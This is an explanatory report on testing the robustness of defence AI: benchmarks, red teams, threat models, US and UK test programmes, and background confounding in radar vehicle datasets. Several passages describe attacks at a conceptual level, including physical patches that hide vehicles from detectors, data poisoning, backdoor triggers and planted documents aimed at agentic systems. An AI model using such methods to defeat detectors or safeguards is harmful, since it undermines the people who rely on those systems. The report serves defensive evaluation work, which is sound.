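# Shared datasets and red-team exercises for testing the robustness of AI in defence and government

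## What robustness testing is and who does it

Robustness testing measures how well an AI system maintains its performance when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. Governments need it before they buy a system and again before they put it into operational use. The systems range from software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs to self-driving trucks and language models that carry out office tasks. Evaluators mostly score systems on shared datasets, where every system is tested on the same items under the same rules, and run red-team exercises, in which authorised people play the adversary.

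A system can be accurate in good conditions without being robust to worse ones. Suppose one drone-mounted detector finds 95 of every 100 trucks in clear daylight and 60 in fog, while a rival finds 88 in daylight and 85 in fog. The first is more accurate in good weather, but the second is more robust to fog. A force that operates in the North Atlantic would probably want the second, but would choose the first if it saw only the daylight figures.

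A claim of robustness refers to particular conditions within an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the buyer means to use the system. It also refers to a particular system under test, meaning the exact model, software and hardware that the evaluators examined. If a contractor later swaps the camera for a cheaper one, the old result may no longer hold.

### Three ways to lose performance

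The drone would face natural degradation if it flew into fog or its sensor added noise to the picture. The detector would then get a worse view of the same kinds of truck it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The drone's view may be perfect, but the developers trained the detector on European trucks against green fields, and it now flies over desert where half the trucks are of a type missing from the training data. In a deliberate attack, someone fixes a printed pattern to the roof of a truck so that the detector will miss it.

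The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, groups the first two together. *SABER*, the summary of its programme on attacking military AI in the field, describes much existing work as dealing with natural degradations that arise from shifts in the data. This is reasonable, since fog and desert both produce inputs unlike the training set. But testers have a practical reason to separate them, because they can add fog or noise to existing photographs by computer, whereas a new region usually means that someone has to take new photographs.

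Attacks differ from natural conditions such as fog because an attacker chooses the conditions deliberately. Fog occurs with some frequency, so an average over many flights gives a reasonable idea of what to expect from it. But if a detector fails on one image in a hundred, and an opponent can work out which kind of image that is and produce it at will, the detector may fail nearly every time it matters. Its 99 percent test score, though correct, would then be of little use for predicting how it performs against that opponent.

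Researchers showed as early as 2014 that they could manipulate AI by controlling its input, according to DARPA. Later work added data poisoning (tampering with the training data), physical patches that hide an object from a detector, and model stealing (building a copy of someone else's model). Researchers have mostly tried these attacks in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and DARPA concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". Dust, movement and distance may spoil an attack that worked in a laboratory. But Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, worries about adversaries who combine several methods, a possibility that Bastian thinks nobody has fully explored.

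### What benchmarks and red teams each do well

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Collecting and labelling the items can be expensive, but scoring another system then takes little more than computing time, and evaluators can repeat the test after every software update. Because every system faces the same items, a buyer can attribute a large gap between two scores to the systems rather than to differences in trial conditions, such as the weather.

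Because a benchmark is fixed, it covers only the conditions its builders thought of and managed to collect. Developers also tune their systems to well-known tests, sometimes without meaning to. Test items can also end up in a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination, and this inflates the score.

A red team is a group of people authorised to act as an adversary and make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Its members do not follow a fixed list of tests. They try out possible weaknesses and adjust their approach to how the system responds, so they can find failures that nobody had listed. They may also design an adaptive attack, which targets the particular defence a system uses. This work takes skilled people and time, and the results depend on who is on the team, how long they have and what they can access. Results from exercises on different systems are therefore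 rarely directly comparable. If a red team finds nothing, a different team, or the same team with more time or access, might still find weaknesses.

Evaluators want both benchmarks and red teams for the same reason that safety engineers use several tools to identify risks: any one of them can miss something. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the risks of general-purpose AI and lists benchmarking and red teaming as separate kinds of evaluation. It argues that the hard part of identifying risks is making sure that none has been overlooked, and that practitioners use several tools at once because people always overlook things. These tools include checklists and experienced specialists who can connect a new situation with past incidents. That passage is about identifying risks, not running tests, but a benchmark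 works much like the checklist and a red team much like the specialist.

Benchmarks and red-team exercises can also each be used to improve the other. If a red team discovers that a detector misses trucks under a certain kind of netting, evaluators can photograph more trucks under that netting and add the images to the benchmark, so that every later system is tested on them. Red teams can use poor benchmark scores to decide where to start.

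### The exemplar dataset

An exemplar dataset is a shared dataset that its makers build to represent a whole class of real tasks, so that results on it can inform decisions about those tasks. Its files may look just like those of any other benchmark, but its makers claim that the results apply beyond the dataset. For example, 10,000 labelled aerial photographs used as a benchmark can show that system A found more trucks than system B in those photographs. As an exemplar dataset, they would have to support the claim that A will be better at watching convoys across a whole region, including places where nobody took a photograph. That claim requires evidence about how the makers chose the photographs, which a high score cannot provide.

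The phrase has no official definition, and the word "exemplar" has a second use in the same field. DARPA wants SABER to produce an "exemplar AI red team". *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an article from AFCEA, an association of defence communications professionals, describes this as the "ideal example" of such a team. In this use, an exemplar is a pattern for others to copy, whereas an exemplar dataset is a sample that represents something larger. A well-documented set of photographs from a single test range in California might be an excellent pattern for other datasets but represent conditions elsewhere poorly.

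### Why defence is a harder case

Military data are often too scarce and secret for the open competition that drives most benchmark research. An army may have only a few dozen usable images of an opponent's newest vehicle, whereas a company that sells driver-assistance software can gather new road footage from its customers' cars. The army may also be unable to show its images to the contractor whose detector it wants to test, let alone publish them as a benchmark.

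Military AI systems face opponents who adapt to their defences. Banks and email providers do too, but they see attacks every day and can adjust. A military system may go for years without meeting its real adversary, who has had that time to study it. Bastian says that no well-developed capability exists to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use for such vulnerabilities, and DARPA set up SABER to fill that gap.

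The failures that matter most may also be rare. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) offers guidance to US national-security agencies, with special attention to uses on which lives and liberties depend. In such uses, an average score can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 items drawn at random from those uses has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such mistake (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), so the system would probably pass even though the test was fair.

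The result of a robustness test can also depend on how much access the tester has to the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in which they had complete control over the data and could see the model's inner workings. Government buyers often have neither, because the supplier keeps the model to itself. A test from outside could then miss weaknesses that an opponent with a stolen copy would find, while a test with full access could exaggerate what an ordinary opponent can do. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme will provide different amounts of information about the system under test to measure this effect.

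### Common tests from the 1960s to now

Government bodies were testing many developers' systems long before the current worry about AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement laboratory, began with automatic fingerprint identification systems in the late 1960s. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* reports hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then, mostly for accuracy and robustness. From the late 1980s, NIST also scored speech recognisers from DARPA-funded teams on shared recordings. In December 2019 it published a study of demographic effects in face recognition, which found that many algorithms wrongly matched people from some groups more often than people from others. This is close to distribution shift in the sense above, because a good overall score concealed a worse one for part of the population.

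Policy guidance came later, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, delivered its final report in March 2021 with a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems. Horvitz and colleagues, whose guidance fed into that chapter, noted that US defence and intelligence agencies had by then adopted principles for AI, but that putting principles into practice was often difficult. They offered their recommended practices as a minimum and expected them to change.

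NIST announced two further programmes in 2024, one on generative AI and one on the risks and impacts of AI in use. Its newest common test is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) launched in July. Data owners contribute a dataset and a task, developers contribute models, and NIST runs the models on data that the developers never see. NIST uses the same metrics for everyone and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. This partly solves the secrecy problem, because owners can have models tested on data they would never release. NIST intends the finished programme to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, so classified images would still need another host.

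AITE is small so far. It opened with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, all image-analysis tasks for models that handle both pictures and text. None is military, so AITE does not yet provide evidence that a defence ministry can use, though its design is worth copying. NIST does not expect one test to serve everybody. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until October, starts from the observation that requirements and methods vary a good deal between fields and uses.

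### The main bodies

Several of the American names changed after an executive order in September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST, for example, now describes its fingerprint work of the 1960s as "SI" measurement. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the new term changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. Much of the literature on testing predates the order and uses the older names.

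DARPA pays for research that the armed forces may use years later, and SABER is its main programme on red-teaming battlefield AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) works closer to the user. It leads the department's rollout of AI and oversees the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and intelligence. An August 2025 memo placed the CDAO under the department's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the department renamed the office on 13 November 2026. The office's new website names only two officials, and Vincent could not get the Pentagon to confirm who runs Maven.

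Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with the companies that build commercial AI. It was the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Secretary announced its reform, which NIST (2025) reported in June of that year. Its current name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of models that might endanger national security. It has also assessed Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In much of this work, evaluators examine what a model could help someone do, such as carry out a cyberattack, rather than whether the model keeps working under pressure. They address both questions when they look for backdoors or other security flaws.

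The AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart and occasional partner, is a research organisation in the Cabinet Office that studies the risks of advanced AI for governments and develops and tests ways to reduce them. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's scientific organisation. It dates from 2001 and employs around 4,800 people, according to *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, Dstl's account of its first 25 years.

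## Stating the claim, the operating conditions and the threat

Before anyone gathers test data, evaluators need to write down the claim they are testing, the conditions under which it should hold and the kind of attacker the system should withstand. These choices determine which images the team collects, how it scores them and what the red team may do. If evaluators wait until the results are in, they or the supplier can pick whichever claim the results support.

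Suppose a defence ministry asks for "robust detection of vehicles in drone imagery". Evaluators could not test a detector against this request, because it leaves open how many vehicles the detector may miss, at what distance and in what light it must work, and which adversaries it must withstand.

### The claim and its threshold

A testable claim names a version of the system, a task, a measure and a threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as success. Buyers often try to avoid setting a threshold by asking for a system as good as the people who do the job now. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement that is hard to establish. It could mean matching average or peak performance, and matching the average person or the best one.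 Human performance also varies a lot on the tasks buyers are likely to give AI. If the ministry accepted such a claim, the supplier might compare its detector with a tired analyst at the end of a shift, while the ministry had its best analyst in mind. They would probably discover the disagreement only after the test, and would then have to pay for another comparison.

Whether a claim sets its threshold for average performance or for each condition can decide which system is judged better. In the previous section, one detector found 95 percent of trucks in clear daylight and 60 percent in fog, while the other found 88 and 85 percent. If 15 percent of flights meet fog and the rest have clear daylight, the first averages 89.75 percent and the second 87.55 percent. The first detector is therefore better on average, but only the second meets a threshold of at least 80 percent in each kind of weather.

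Average and worst-case claims also need different tests, according to the Department of Defense. For an average, testers can choose a spread of conditions in advance, measure performance there and estimate what happens in between. The estimate assumes that performance changes smoothly between conditions. With machine-learning models it often doesn't, so this method tends to make them look more predictable than they are. To find the worst failures, testers have to search for them, using each result to decide what to try next. A ministry that wants a worst-case guarantee therefore has to pay for both kinds of testing. The department asks testers to check that a requirement can be tested in principle and that the programme can afford the test. For example, confirming a threshold of 99 percent usually takes far more images than confirming one of 90 percent.

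### The level of the test

Evaluators can test the detector model alone, the whole drone (including its camera, computer and radio link), or a mission in which soldiers use the drone to find an opposing force. Testing the model takes only image files and computing time, while testing the whole drone requires aircraft, airspace, vehicles to look for and suitable weather.

Mission tests also involve the people who use the system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes this operational testing as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. These tests are expensive to repeat, and when one goes badly it can be hard to tell whether the model, the radio or the operator was at fault.

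A good score for the model does not guarantee a good score for the drone and its crew. If the model marks 90 percent of vehicles and the operator notices 80 percent of those marks, the crew finds 72 percent of the vehicles, unless the operator also spots some that the model missed. Testing the parts separately can also miss a weakness in how they interact. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a security team that checks a system's ordinary software while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may be satisfied even though nobody has checked whether a manipulated camera image could make the robot move dangerously.

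The level also affects how evaluators create difficult conditions. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) distinguish between changing a sensor's measurements and changing the world it measures. To test a speech recogniser, for example, evaluators can add noise to a recording or have someone repeat a phrase in a noisy room. Altering the recording is usually cheaper, but the added noise can be hard to relate to real conditions, so Brown et al. recommend also testing real changes where possible.

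If the ministry's claim does not specify the level, the supplier may report 92 percent from a large model running on a server. The ministry may then learn in flight trials that the drone's own computer can run only a smaller model.

### The operating domain

Engineers can often describe an aircraft's operating conditions with a few limits, such as a range of altitudes and speeds. Performance mostly changes gradually within those limits, and engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. Testers usually have no such theory for machine learning, as the Department of Defense points out, and a model may perform poorly at scattered points throughout the range instead of at its edges. A detector that works at 500 and 1,500 metres might fail at 1,000. Evaluators therefore do better to list the operating conditions as factors, each with a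 set of values, so that everyone can see which combinations the test includes.

Brown and colleagues suggest factors that describe the target (its size, colour and material), the sensor (its location and sensitivity) and the surroundings (clutter, time of day and weather). They also want evaluators to estimate how likely each condition is, using experts and intelligence reports, and to revise the estimates when expectations about the threat change. Before a war starts, these estimates may be little better than guesses. They acknowledge that the resulting bias is hard to quantify, and suggest measuring performance separately on parts of the test set. A commander who expects more desert than the evaluators did can then check the score for desert conditions.

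Each value needs a boundary that two people would apply in the same way. If "twilight" has no definition, one photographer may use the label for images taken before sunset and another for images taken after it. Longer lists of values also create more combinations to test, because the numbers of values multiply. Four vehicle classes on three kinds of terrain make 12 combinations, and three kinds of light raise the total to 36.

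Evaluators should also write down which conditions lie outside the domain. Kapusta and colleagues include foreseeable misuse in the description of a system's scope, and a crew in trouble might well fly a daytime detector at night. Evaluators could run a few night tests to see how badly it fails, and should at least tell operators which conditions they tested. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's specific request to describe operating conditions for AI comes from supplementary CDAO guidance. The core testing instructions do not fully include this request, so a programme that follows only those instructions could overlook it.

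### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has terms for most of these. It divides attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making a model give wrong outputs and extracting private information about the model or its training data. Someone attacking the ministry's detector might try to slow it down, make it miss a truck or recover secret photographs from it. Evaluators would measure the results as delays, missed vehicles and leaked images, so no single score can show that the detector is "secure against attack".

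The taxonomy describes an attacker's access through six capabilities: control over part of the training data, the labels on those data, the model's parameters, its source code, and the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to query the model and see its answers. Some attacks need several of these. To use a backdoor, an attacker typically plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the finished model the same pattern to cause the intended error. A test that alters only the inputs to a finished model would probably miss the backdoor.

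NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything, through grey-box attacks to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees. NIST considers full knowledge a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing against the worst case. White-box testing also needs the supplier's cooperation. The Department of Defense suggests that buyers could sometimes invite bids with different amounts of information sharing, while testers advise on how much time and money each option would save.

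A test needs to specify the attacker's budget, although NIST does not include it among the dimensions by which it classifies attacks. An attack that occupies a team of specialists for six months and hides one truck is a different problem from a pattern that any soldier can print. A red team also needs the budget to decide when to stop, since two days without a successful attack is weak evidence of robustness if the real opponent has two years. Without an agreed threat model, suppliers can dismiss a successful attack on their detector as unrealistic, or advertise a detector that survives the test as resistant to attacks in general.

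*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a new draft of the taxonomy, keeps goals, capabilities and knowledge as the main dimensions and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web. For these systems, the section on access also has to cover web pages and documents that an attacker could plant for the system to read.

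### The vehicle detector written out

The ministry's evaluators settle on five factors for the operating domain.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Vehicle class (4) | Car or pickup; truck; wheeled armoured vehicle; tracked armoured vehicle |
| Terrain (3) | Farmland; desert; town |
| Light (3) | Sun up with sharp shadows; sun up without sharp shadows; twilight, with the sun up to 6 degrees below the horizon |
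| Range from camera to vehicle (4) | 200–500 m; 500–1,000 m; 1,000–1,500 m; 1,500–2,000 m |
| Concealment by trees, buildings or netting (3) | None; up to half of the vehicle's outline; more than half but no more than three-quarters |

These values make 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 full combinations. Night, snow and heavy rain are outside the domain. A fourth kind of terrain would raise the total to 576. The evaluators then write the claim:

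> Version 2.1 of the detector, given still images from the drone's standard camera, finds at least 90 percent of the vehicles in view, averaged over the operating domain and weighted by how often the force expects to meet each combination of conditions. It finds at least 75 percent for each value of each factor, such as twilight or desert. It raises no more than one false alarm per 20 images. When an attacker acts within the threat model, the detector still finds at least 70 percent of the vehicles the attacker tries to hide.

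To "find" a vehicle, the detector has to draw a box around it that matches the box drawn by a human labeller. The area that the two boxes share must be at least half of the total area that they cover together. The detector does not have to name the vehicle's class. The threat model completes the set:

> The attacker wants the detector to miss particular vehicles. The attacker knows which published model the developers started from, but has neither the finished detector nor its training images. The attacker can paint the vehicles or attach printed patterns to them, covering up to a quarter of the surface the drone can see. The attacker cannot reach the drone, its radio link or the training data, and cannot send images to the detector. Two engineers with ordinary commercial computers have three months to prepare, and the attacker can then spend $500 and one hour of work on each vehicle.

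This is a model-level claim, so it covers neither the radio link nor the operator. The 75 percent floor applies to the 17 single values, not the 432 combinations. The detector could therefore pass while missing nearly every half-hidden pickup in the desert at twilight. A floor for each combination would close that gap, but the ministry would need enough images of every combination to measure it.

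In NIST's terms this is a grey-box threat, and the result would no longer apply if someone stole the finished detector. The ministry could also commission a white-box test and report it separately. The assumption about training data is weaker than it seems, because even if the developers guarded their own photographs, they started from a model that somebody else trained, and an attacker could have tampered with that model before it was published. Writing the assumption down at least gives a reviewer a chance to spot this weakness.

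### What three frameworks ask for

Brown and colleagues wrote their principles at Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre at MIT, because they had often seen the defence community neglect normal machine-learning practice. They ask Pentagon evaluators to use a large and varied test set, keep it strictly separate from the design data, and test models on slightly altered inputs and on data that differ from what the designers expected. They also advise evaluators to plot performance against the size of the change and mark the threshold on the graph. Evaluators should then prefer a model that stays above the threshold under larger changes, even if it scores somewhat lower on unaltered images.

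For attacks, they ask evaluators to compute the most damaging change to each input, and they treat the resulting curve as a lower bound on robustness. This holds only if the search finds that change, and a weak search will make the model look too robust. They also measure attacks by the size of the change, for example how far the pixel values move. That shows how much alteration the detector tolerates, but not whether an attacker with $500 and a printed pattern could produce it, so the ministry would still need its threat model.

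The 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom worked at the CDAO, covers the whole life of a system. Its core is an assurance case: a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. The top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will do what its users intend "without introducing unacceptable risks". Developers then divide this into narrower claims, such as the one about the vehicle detector.

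They do this in a preparation phase of eight steps, before the main assessments begin. They start an assurance plan, describe the need, document the system and its scope, and identify issues specific to AI. They then define the claims, decide what evidence will support each one and who will review it, complete the plan, and set out how to keep the case valid after fielding. Threats count as one external cause of risk, alongside causes such as poor data, but none of the eight steps is devoted to a threat model, so a team could complete them all with only a one-line, vague description of its attacker.

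TEVV-Athlon, the draft framework NIST published in August 2026, is the most general of the three. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation sets its own objectives, then builds an assessment from what NIST calls Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, the framework's units for the concepts to be measured. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". Because the organisation sets the objectives, the assessment will probably include an attacker only if resistance to attack is one of them.

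According to Marks, the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A written threshold carries this risk, since a supplier that knows the ministry wants 90 percent will work towards 90 percent on the test. Brown and colleagues similarly warn that evaluations that reward accuracy on a known test set may favour a model that has memorised it. They recommend publishing the requirement but keeping the test data from the developer.

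The ministry could use all three together, with TEVV-Athlon to settle what it needs to know, the assurance framework to organise the claims and evidence, and the 2021 principles to design the tests of the model. It would still have to choose the 90 percent itself, because Kapusta and colleagues deliberately prescribe no level of performance or risk, and Brown and colleagues say only that evaluators may set a lower requirement for data very unlike what the designers expected. The ministry has to base the number on the mission. The force may be able to tolerate a detector that misses one vehicle in ten if drones pass over each road several times a day, but perhaps not if a single missed vehicle could ambush a convoy.

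## Collecting and labelling a shared dataset

The ministry's evaluators have a claim to test and 432 combinations of conditions, but no images yet. They need to decide what to record and where, label the images, check the labels, document how they made the dataset and agree on who may use it. Recording mistakes are usually the most expensive, because the evaluators may not notice them until the vehicles and crews have gone home.

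### Planning the recording

Some factors are much easier to vary than others. A drone can move from 500 to 1,500 metres away in a minute or two, but changing the terrain from farmland to desert may mean shipping tanks abroad. Twilight accounts for 144 of the 432 combinations, but under the ministry's definition it lasts little more than half an hour at dawn and again at dusk in much of Europe. If the crews park one vehicle of each class in view, a drone flying away from the vehicles can record all 16 pairings of class and range in one pass. Three passes, with the crews changing each vehicle's concealment in between, cover the 48 twilight combinations for one terrain.

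That yields one picture per combination, which is far too few to measure performance on each one. In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) tested mine detectors on 1,320 real drone images spread over 264 combinations of season, light, altitude and the blend of visible and thermal pictures. An average of five images is too few to measure performance reliably on any one combination, but the researchers could still compare seasons or altitudes because each had hundreds of images. The ministry can pool its pictures in the same way, because its 75 percent floor applies to single values such as twilight.

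Extra frames from the same flight over a site add little variety. A minute of video can contain more than a thousand frames, but they all show the same few vehicles in the same light. The collection plan should therefore specify how many vehicles, sites and days to cover, as well as how many images to collect. Visiting each site again on a different day also helps to separate the effects of terrain and weather. If all the desert flights take place on one hazy day, nobody can tell whether the sand or the haze caused a poor score.

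### The Dstl trials

In December 2022, Dstl reported a trial on its range around Salisbury Plain, held because defence suppliers lacked images for target recognition. The UK government's *Dstl hosts pioneering trial to aid AI target recognition* describes tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers in five areas of the range. Dstl staff drove these vehicles and positioned them as they might stand in battle, among buildings and non-threat vehicles. Five companies (Thales, MBDA, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin and Frazer-Nash) recorded them with visible-light and infrared sensors, against different terrain and with camouflage and obscurants such as smoke.

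Without the non-threat vehicles, a system that labelled every vehicle a threat would never be wrong. Dstl did not state how many images the companies recorded or whether every vehicle visited all five areas, so outsiders cannot judge how well the trial separated vehicles from backgrounds.

The companies gave their recordings to the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which owns the dataset, and kept access so they could train their own algorithms. The MOD's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment and Support, managed the contracts and hosts the data on a defence cloud service, where other suppliers can also use the image library. The arrangement looks sensible, because the companies got to record armoured vehicles they could not easily have hired, and the MOD got recordings from several companies' sensors without depending on any of them for access. But it suits training better than testing. A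 system from one of the five companies may have trained on these images, so a high score on them would prove little. The MOD could have avoided this by withholding one area's images from everyone, but there is no mention of this in the government's account.

Dstl's next reported collection, in September 2023, was a five-day beach landing in Hampshire with about 130 people and 13 vessels. Chuter (2023) reports in *Britain unveils details on AI defense programs* that more than 50 cameras and sensors gathered visual, infrared, sonar and radar data, and that organisers logged the weather, the sea state and the positions of sensors and craft. Savage reports in *UK holds beach landing exercise to train and develop AI technologies* that people landed as a coordinated military unit in one scenario and left the boats in deliberate chaos in another. A system trained only on orderly landings might not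 recognise a chaotic one.

The third trial in the WINTERMUTE series took place at Portland Harbour in Dorset in March 2025. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*, published that May, reports around 200 participants, including Dstl scientists, sailors, air crews, industry representatives and partners from the United States and Australia. Over five days they recorded visual, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft with and without crews, all acting out missions. Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that coordinated the trial, describes its role in *At the heart of the UK’s largest multi-domain AI defence trial* (2025). It had under five months to plan and carry out the work, with more than 15 suppliers and several terabytes of data to manage. Its drone team also gathered data for its own algorithms.

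At least one supplier used the occasion to show a product. Shephard Media's *Chess Dynamics successfully demonstrates Vision4ce AI-driven tracker* describes software following ships, helicopters, drones and land vehicles against cluttered backgrounds. The seller ran this demonstration, and there is no published comparison with rival trackers.

Dstl has not announced a fourth WINTERMUTE trial, and no published study appears to use data from the third. Dstl has since developed ANVIL, a set of computer-vision tools that helps drone crews find targets. The UK government's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* reports that crews can adapt ANVIL to new targets within 24 hours, but does not identify the images used to develop it. The public record therefore shows how much effort went into WINTERMUTE, but not whether results on its data predict performance elsewhere.

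Britain also has access to images from a real war through an agreement it signed in August 2026 to use Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which holds about 5 million battlefield images and video frames for training and testing (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The terms are stricter than at Salisbury Plain. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, and Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its troops (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The images show real camouflage and damage, which a staged trial can only imitate. But nobody planned their collection around a list of factors, and they come from the places where Ukrainian forces had sensors. A class of vehicle that mostly fought in one region will therefore mostly appear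 against that region's background.

### When the background gives the answer away

Confounding occurs when something irrelevant varies with the class, so a system can use it to guess the class. If crews recorded every tank in the desert and every truck on farmland, a classifier could get a perfect score by telling sand from grass.

The classic defence example is MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through cloud. In the standard test, developers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

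Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders identified the correct vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

This result shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network uses this information when the vehicle is also visible. A network given only the vehicles reached 98.5 percent accuracy. Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya cites, tested this reliance more directly by removing the ground from the test images of a classifier trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, though the unfamiliar blank areas may have caused part of the fall.

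Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground each contributed to a network's score for the correct class. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who act together. If v is the network's score when it sees only the regions in brackets, and noise replaces the others, the credit due to the ground is:

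> ⅓ [v(ground) − v(nothing)] + ⅙ [v(ground, vehicle) − v(vehicle)] + ⅙ [v(ground, shadow) − v(shadow)] + ⅓ [v(all three) − v(vehicle, shadow)]

Each bracketed term is the gain from adding the ground to the input the network already had. Across eight networks, the ground's share of the total ranged from 27 to 50 percent. In the network with the highest test accuracy, the ground's share was larger than the vehicle's.

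The contrast between vehicle and ground differed from class to class but was similar in the training and test images of the same class. When the researchers evened out the contrast, the ground contributed less, though large networks still used its texture. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants can change a radar echo. Outsiders cannot trace the cause much further because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

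Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists the background as one of the dataset's major flaws but notes that MSTAR was still the standard benchmark.

A larger dataset with more varied scenes has not solved the problem. ATRNet-STAR has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, but its standard test divides the images at random, so the same scenes appear in both training and testing. Shaya's network scored 90.8 percent on whole images and 63.3 percent on images with the vehicles removed, where guessing would score 2.5 percent. When Shaya kept some scenes out of training, the network scored 96.8 percent on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new scenes. Its score on the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent when Shaya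 trained and tested it on the vehicles alone. This is stronger evidence of harm than the MSTAR results, because removing the background improved accuracy. SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored even higher than the first network on images with the vehicles removed and also failed on new scenes.

Gaps in a collection can also cause confounding if they affect only some classes. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types seen from both a shallow and a steep angle, and on 10 types seen only from the shallow one. On steep images of those 10, accuracy was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had any steep training images. The networks labelled nearly nine in ten of these images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because they had learned to associate the steep angle with those types.

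The ministry's crews can prevent much of this by placing every class of vehicle on every terrain and swapping the parking spots between passes. The evaluators can then reserve whole sites for testing, so that memorising a field doesn't improve a detector's score. They can also run Shaya's check on the first day's images, which means blanking out the vehicles and testing whether a classifier can still guess the class. If it can, the crews can move the tanks before collecting more images.

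### Labels and records

A labeller draws a box around each vehicle and records its class and how much of it is hidden. At a staged trial, the organisers can take the class from a log of which vehicle stood where, instead of relying on what someone can make out in a blurred picture. The log also reveals vehicles that the labellers overlooked. Suppose 100 vehicles are in view, the labellers notice 90, and the detector finds 81 of those and none of the rest. The detector has found 81 percent of the vehicles, but its test score is 90 percent, just enough to meet the ministry's claim. If a better detector found some of the other ten, they would be counted as false alarms. This is a particular risk with battlefield images, because nobody has a log of where the enemy's vehicles were.

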